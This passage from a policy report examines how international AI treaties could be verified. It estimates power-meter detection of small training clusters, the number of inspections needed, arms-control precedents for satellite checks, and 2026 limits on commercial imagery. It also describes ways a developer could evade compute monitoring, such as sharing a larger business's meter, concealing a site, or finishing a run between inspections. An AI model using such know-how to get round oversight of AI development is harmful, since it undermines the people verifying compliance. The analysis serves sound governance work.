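About 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kW on average, so the size of the load alone would not identify a cluster. The load's daily pattern is more distinctive, because AI chips run day and night, which keeps their average load close to their peak. Most businesses use far less electricity at night, and their average load is about half their peak.

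Parshall looked for ordinary buildings with similarly flat power use, averaging more than 90 percent of the peak in a typical month. Among buildings that used over 50 kW, he found 6 out of 796 in a set of real meter readings, but only about 8 out of 492,000 in a computer model of the country's buildings. If the real readings were representative, about 3,700 of the 492,000 would have power use this flat.

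Visiting even 3,700 buildings would be manageable. But a 16-chip cluster on its own meter uses about half as much power as the smallest buildings in this comparison, and Parshall gives no equivalent figure for buildings that use so little. Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about small sites, for which they see no distinctive power signature because supermarkets, cold stores and telephone exchanges also use power around the clock.

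Most of the data for such a search already exist. About 85 percent of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters, which record usage every 15 minutes or every hour, often enough to calculate average and peak usage. Utilities also monitor the roughly 200,000 feeder lines that carry power from local substations to customers.

A feeder's meter might show when a cluster starts up. In readings from a substation meter with a load of about 1 MW, ordinary equipment caused daytime jumps of 30 to 53 kW, which would hide the cluster's jump of 26 kW. At night, the cluster's jump would be seven to eight times the background noise. It would also stand out during the day on the California Institute of Technology's campus, where meters at several levels let Parshall subtract the known loads. He has not tested this with the less accurate meters that utilities normally have on feeders.

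Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering parts of its network with the amount its customers' meters recorded. A gap between the two pointed to theft, and readings from about 9,000 devices helped the company estimate where it was happening. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

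Parshall estimates that there were around 4,000 growing sites at the peak, using 20 to 40 kW each. That is consistent with 850 GWh a year, which averages about 24 kW per site, almost the same as a 16-chip cluster. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because the growers were stealing their electricity, which left a gap in the utility's accounts. An AI developer who paid the bill would leave no gap, so the utility would have to notice the pattern of use instead.

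Sacramento's utility listed customers whose average load exceeded 3.8 kW, about a seventh of what a 16-chip cluster uses, and passed the lists to the police. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has sued over the practice. Parshall notes that American law gives businesses less protection from such searches than it gives households.

Inspectors cannot identify a cluster from electricity data if it shares a meter with a much larger business, so they have to visit buildings at random. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to mask a cluster in this way. The table shows how many visits a year would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. The figures for 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, come from extending his method to a smaller run.

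| Size of the forbidden run | 16-chip clusters needed | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | About 91,000 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more clusters, and inspectors have to find only one. The first three rows require fewer inspections than the 30,000 or so that America's workplace safety agency makes each year, but the draft treaty's limit would require three times that number. All these figures assume that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips. In Parshall's worst case for inspectors, where small clusters can sit within much larger businesses, catching a run of 10^25 FLOP would require about 40,000 inspections a year.

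Whether 95 percent is the right target depends on how much the developer stands to gain relative to the penalty. According to Parshall, a rational developer will cheat only if the chance of being caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). If the gain and the penalty are equal, a 50 percent chance of detection deters cheating. If the gain is 19 times as large as the penalty, inspectors need a 95 percent chance of detection.

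Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own electricity and assumes that inspectors can trust the readings. That assumption is reasonable for a government searching its own country, but foreign inspectors would depend on the host's utilities. Wasil and colleagues count energy monitoring among the methods that need no consent, partly because a state could obtain grid data through espionage. Koopmanschap and Barten think energy monitoring is of limited use against a hostile state because it requires cooperation from utilities. They see it mainly as a complement to satellites, because a building that looks ordinary from above may use an unusual amount of power.

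## What do arms control treaties show about checking from orbit?

A foreign inspector needs a utility's help to read its meters, but a satellite needs nobody's consent. The United States and the Soviet Union have relied on this since 1972, when they signed their first agreements to limit nuclear arms. The Soviet side feared espionage and refused to admit inspectors, so the two countries checked each other by national technical means, chiefly satellites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asks what such treaties can teach anyone drafting one on AI. (Mauricio Baker later led the work on *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.)

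### Counting launchers

The negotiators of the 1972 agreements known as SALT I chose limits that satellites could check. The agreements capped missile launchers, such as silos and submarine tubes, rather than missiles or warheads. An army can store a missile in a shed, out of a satellite's view, but a silo is recognisable from orbit because it is a deep hole in open country with a heavy lid and has no other use.

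Satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried, so later treaties added inspections. Under the INF Treaty, START I and New START, each side declared where its missiles were, and inspectors made between 10 and 28 visits a year to check. They mostly used simple methods, such as counting and measuring. They visited only declared sites, leaving satellites and, presumably, spies to search for undeclared ones.

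An AI treaty could divide the work in much the same way, with satellites looking for large buildings and inspectors counting the chips inside. Satellite monitoring would also be the part most likely to continue if the parties fell out. American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's bases in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, but each country can still photograph the other's silos from orbit.

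### A promise not to hide

Under SALT I, each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide things from them deliberately. Baker says such promises rule out jamming a satellite, for example, or putting nets over mobile missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, remembered non-interference as "one of the earliest and easiest points of agreement". Some treaties went further and required a side to display its weapons, for instance by opening a roof so that satellites could see in.

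*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests a similar commitment for AI. At present, an owner who builds a data centre underground, or pumps its heat into a lake to hide it, breaks no arms control rule. If a treaty banned concealment, hiding the site would be a violation, and an inspector could prove it without showing what the chips were doing.

Such a clause would be harder to write for data centres than for missiles, because some ordinary designs, such as Amazon's standard halls, already show little cooling equipment from above. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, part of SALT I, dealt with a similar difficulty by exempting existing construction practices from its ban on concealment. An AI treaty with the same exemption would allow Amazon's design, but a violator could copy it. Negotiators might do better to borrow the open-roof idea and require any large site to keep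 its cooling equipment visible from above.

### How nuclear inspectors use pictures

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. It has no satellites and buys commercial images. States must submit the designs of their nuclear facilities, and the agency compares these with the images and with what its inspectors measure on site. It also uses the images to plan visits.

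All of this concerns sites the agency already knows about. According to Baker, the agency relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites, and its own analysis has not been able to replace those tips.

Syria's secret reactor shows how a tip and an image can work together. According to senior American officials who briefed reporters in April 2008, intelligence agencies received reports in 2005 that Syria and North Korea were cooperating on a project somewhere in the Deir ez-Zor region. Analysts searched images of the area and found a large, unexplained building near the Euphrates. They could not tell what it was for, partly because Syria had surrounded it with thin outer walls and a false roof. In spring 2007 the Americans obtained photographs taken inside, which showed a nuclear reactor. Israel bombed the building that September.

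The IAEA later concluded that Syria had very likely been building a reactor, based partly on purchase records. Syria's atomic energy agency had bought large quantities of the mineral barite, supposedly to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid. After the building was destroyed, the Syrian agency asked the supplier to stop deliveries.

Iraq is the best-known failure. Before the 1991 Gulf War, it was enriching uranium at a large plant at Tarmiya with giant electromagnets, a method other countries had abandoned decades earlier. American intelligence agencies had satellites over Iraq but did not recognise Tarmiya as a nuclear site. They understood the programme only after the war, when a defector explained it. IAEA inspectors had been visiting Iraq's declared facilities throughout, but their agreement was meant to verify what Iraq had declared,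 not to uncover secret plants.

Governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask for access to almost any location in a country that accepts it. More than half of the states without nuclear weapons have accepted it. For AI, the two cases suggest that an image is most useful to someone who already has a reason to search a particular region, and that analysts can overlook a large plant if its design is unfamiliar. A treaty also has to give inspectors a way to follow up on what they find.

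### Silos, centrifuges, germs and code

How much of this experience carries over depends on what an AI treaty forbids.

| Object of the rule | Size from above | Civilian use | Number of sites | Does the forbidden act show outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Small but distinctive | None | Over 1,000 in each superpower in 1972 | Yes, because building one is the act |
| Enrichment plants | Large halls, though some are underground | Reactor fuel | Dozens | No, the same centrifuges can serve both purposes |
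| Data centres above 10 MW | Halls with cooling equipment | Almost everything they do | About 300 to 1,300 in 2023, most of them not for AI | Construction does, training does not |
| Clusters near 16 H100s | Nothing distinctive | Research and business | Potentially any commercial building | No |
| Biological weapons | An ordinary laboratory or factory | Medicines and vaccines | Thousands of laboratories | Rarely |
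| Cyber weapons | Nothing | Security testing | Any computer | Not until someone uses them |

If a treaty capped the number of gigawatt data centres, a forbidden site would be much like a missile silo, because building it would break the rule and be visible from orbit. If a treaty limited training, the closest match would be a uranium enrichment plant. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can be rearranged to make bomb material without changing the building around them, so the IAEA measures and samples the uranium inside.

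Nuclear tests are at the other extreme. An explosion shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres, so a worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations can detect one even if nobody knows where to look. Satellite images add some context, as when the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used commercial ones to show new tunnelling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's test site. An AI training run sends out no signal comparable to an explosion's.

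The lower the threshold, the more an AI treaty resembles a ban on biological weapons, which is a discouraging precedent. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same fermenters. Cyber weapons are even harder to detect from above, because a programmer can write one on a laptop and, as with a trained AI model, copy it at almost no cost.

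### Baker's optimism and its limits

Baker considers rules on training runs that need thousands of specialised chips, and argues that the difficulties of verifying compliance could be reduced to a level that states have managed before. For example, the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were, which is a precedent for governments that may not want to reveal where their data centres are. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, roughly the price of 4,800 H100s. Baker's rough estimate is that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be similar or lower, so money need not be an obstacle.

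This optimism depends on preparation. Governments would need a secure and affordable way to check what chips have done without exposing secrets, and Ansari still rated that kind of hardware as unready in 2026. They would also need an initial, incomplete inspection system that they could expand quickly. Satellites play only a supporting part in Baker's scheme, so even if he is right about AI treaties in general, it does not follow that overhead images could enforce one.

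The nuclear record also proves less than it seems to. Baker finds that the strongest inspection system for each type of treaty has no known major failures. But he counts at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and nobody would know about an attempt that had succeeded. If there were three attempts and inspectors caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 63 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

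The best argument against the analogy is that a developer could break a training limit long before the next inspection. The IAEA schedules its visits so that inspectors would notice missing material before a state could finish a bomb, typically every one, three or twelve months. At peak speed, a site with 10,000 H100s could exceed the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in 28 hours. An inspector who arrived a month later would find every chip still in place. Missing uranium, by contrast, would show up as a discrepancy in the site's records, and uranium is unusually easy to track because it is rare and radioactive.

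Another difference is that the compute needed for a given AI capability shrinks threefold every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. The IAEA estimates that a bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, though critics think the agency's figures are several times too high.

These objections nearly rule out using nuclear-style visits to enforce a limit on training, unless inspectors leave behind equipment that monitors the chips continuously. They matter much less for a rule about large buildings, because construction is slow enough to give satellites and inspectors plenty of time.

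### Who controls the pictures?

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties in 1972, each could check the other's compliance with its own satellites. Most public research on data centres relies on images taken by others, and 2026 showed how easily that supply can stop.

Planet Labs, a company in San Francisco, has more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the Earth's land every day. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. In early March, Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days, and it soon extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reported for Reuters on 4 April that the company would withhold images of the conflict region taken since 9 March until the war ended. Planet said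 the American government had asked all providers to do this. Its competitor Vantor said that nobody in the government had contacted it, but it was already restricting who could buy images of parts of the Middle East.

American satellite companies have needed a federal licence since 1992, and *Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) explains that the licence lets the government make them withhold images for reasons of national security. The government has never formally used this power, known as shutter control. In October 2001 the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution. In 2026 the government, which is also these companies' biggest customer, only had to ask them to withhold images.

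None of this concerned AI, but it could have affected people who watch data centres. The March delay covered the Gulf states, including the United Arab Emirates, where the Federation of American Scientists had tracked construction at Ajman. A two-week delay would hardly matter for such a project, but a gap of several months could temporarily hide a whole stage of building. Planet's satellites kept recording, and in July the company reopened access to images of nearly 800 places in Iran, according to InternetUA's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану* (2026), which cites the BBC. An inspector who got the images late could still establish when a building went up, though perhaps not in time to stop anyone using it.

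The restrictions are still in place. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported at the end of November that Planet's limits also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the US House intelligence committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole commercial imagery industry.

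Free public images can also be restricted. In November the European Commission acknowledged restricting some pictures from Copernicus, the programme that runs the Sentinel satellites. The investigative group Bellingcat had found that images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank had been appearing more than 24 hours late since March. Noovo Info's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026) adds that in July the EU had announced a similar delay for the Gulf of Oman at Washington's request, then declared that decision void two weeks later. A one-day delay is harmless for checking data centres, but it matters more that an American request could influence a European programme at all.

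### Checking without satellites of one's own

A state with no satellites can buy images from sellers in several countries. After Planet's blackout, journalists turned to European, South American and Asian suppliers, and Airbus charged them a few hundred dollars per image. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply the images American companies were withholding.

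Even pictures from a party to a dispute can be used. To document damage to American bases in the Gulf, the Washington Post located 128 images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against free Sentinel-2 pictures (Kelevitch, 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*). A small country could do the same with an image of a data centre supplied by a rival of the suspected state, but Sentinel-2's images are so coarse that they could confirm only that the hall was there. They might not reveal that a forger had added or removed a row of chillers.

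Owning satellites gives a state more control, but seldom complete control. The United Arab Emirates now has five radar satellites that can resolve details of 25 centimetres, and it decides where to point them. But it built them with the Finnish company Iceye, so it still depends partly on European export rules. In Kelevitch's view, the Gulf states have exchanged one foreign dependence for another. Pakistan relied on Chinese rockets to launch all of its satellites.

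A treaty with many members could instead require states with satellites to share their images, or set up an agency with its own satellites. France proposed such an agency to the United Nations in 1978, but neither superpower supported it, and nobody built it. Independent images matter more for AI because so much of the hardware is in the United States, and a government that wanted to check American data centres would be unwise to rely only on companies that the US government licenses. China has its own satellites and would not have this problem, so a treaty between China and the United States could work much as SALT I did.

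### What AI agreements say about looking from above

So far, researchers have proposed overhead checks, but governments have not announced any commitments to use them. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary promises by companies. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These checks all take place inside the companies.

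The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would pursue the Manchester Compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact's aims are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. It has no agreed text yet, so whether the independent checks include satellite images will depend on what the governments negotiate.

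The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 list of ways to verify AI development consists of audits, software records, hardware mechanisms and protection for whistleblowers. It does not include satellites. The Federation of American Scientists recommends using satellite imagery alongside other sources to check compliance with future agreements. Neither body has the power to put its ideas into a treaty.

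Governments could take a modest first step by promising not to hide large data centres from satellites. This would need no new technology or inspectors, and it would fit Baker's advice to begin with a limited system and expand it later. Governments would still have to agree on what counts as hiding.
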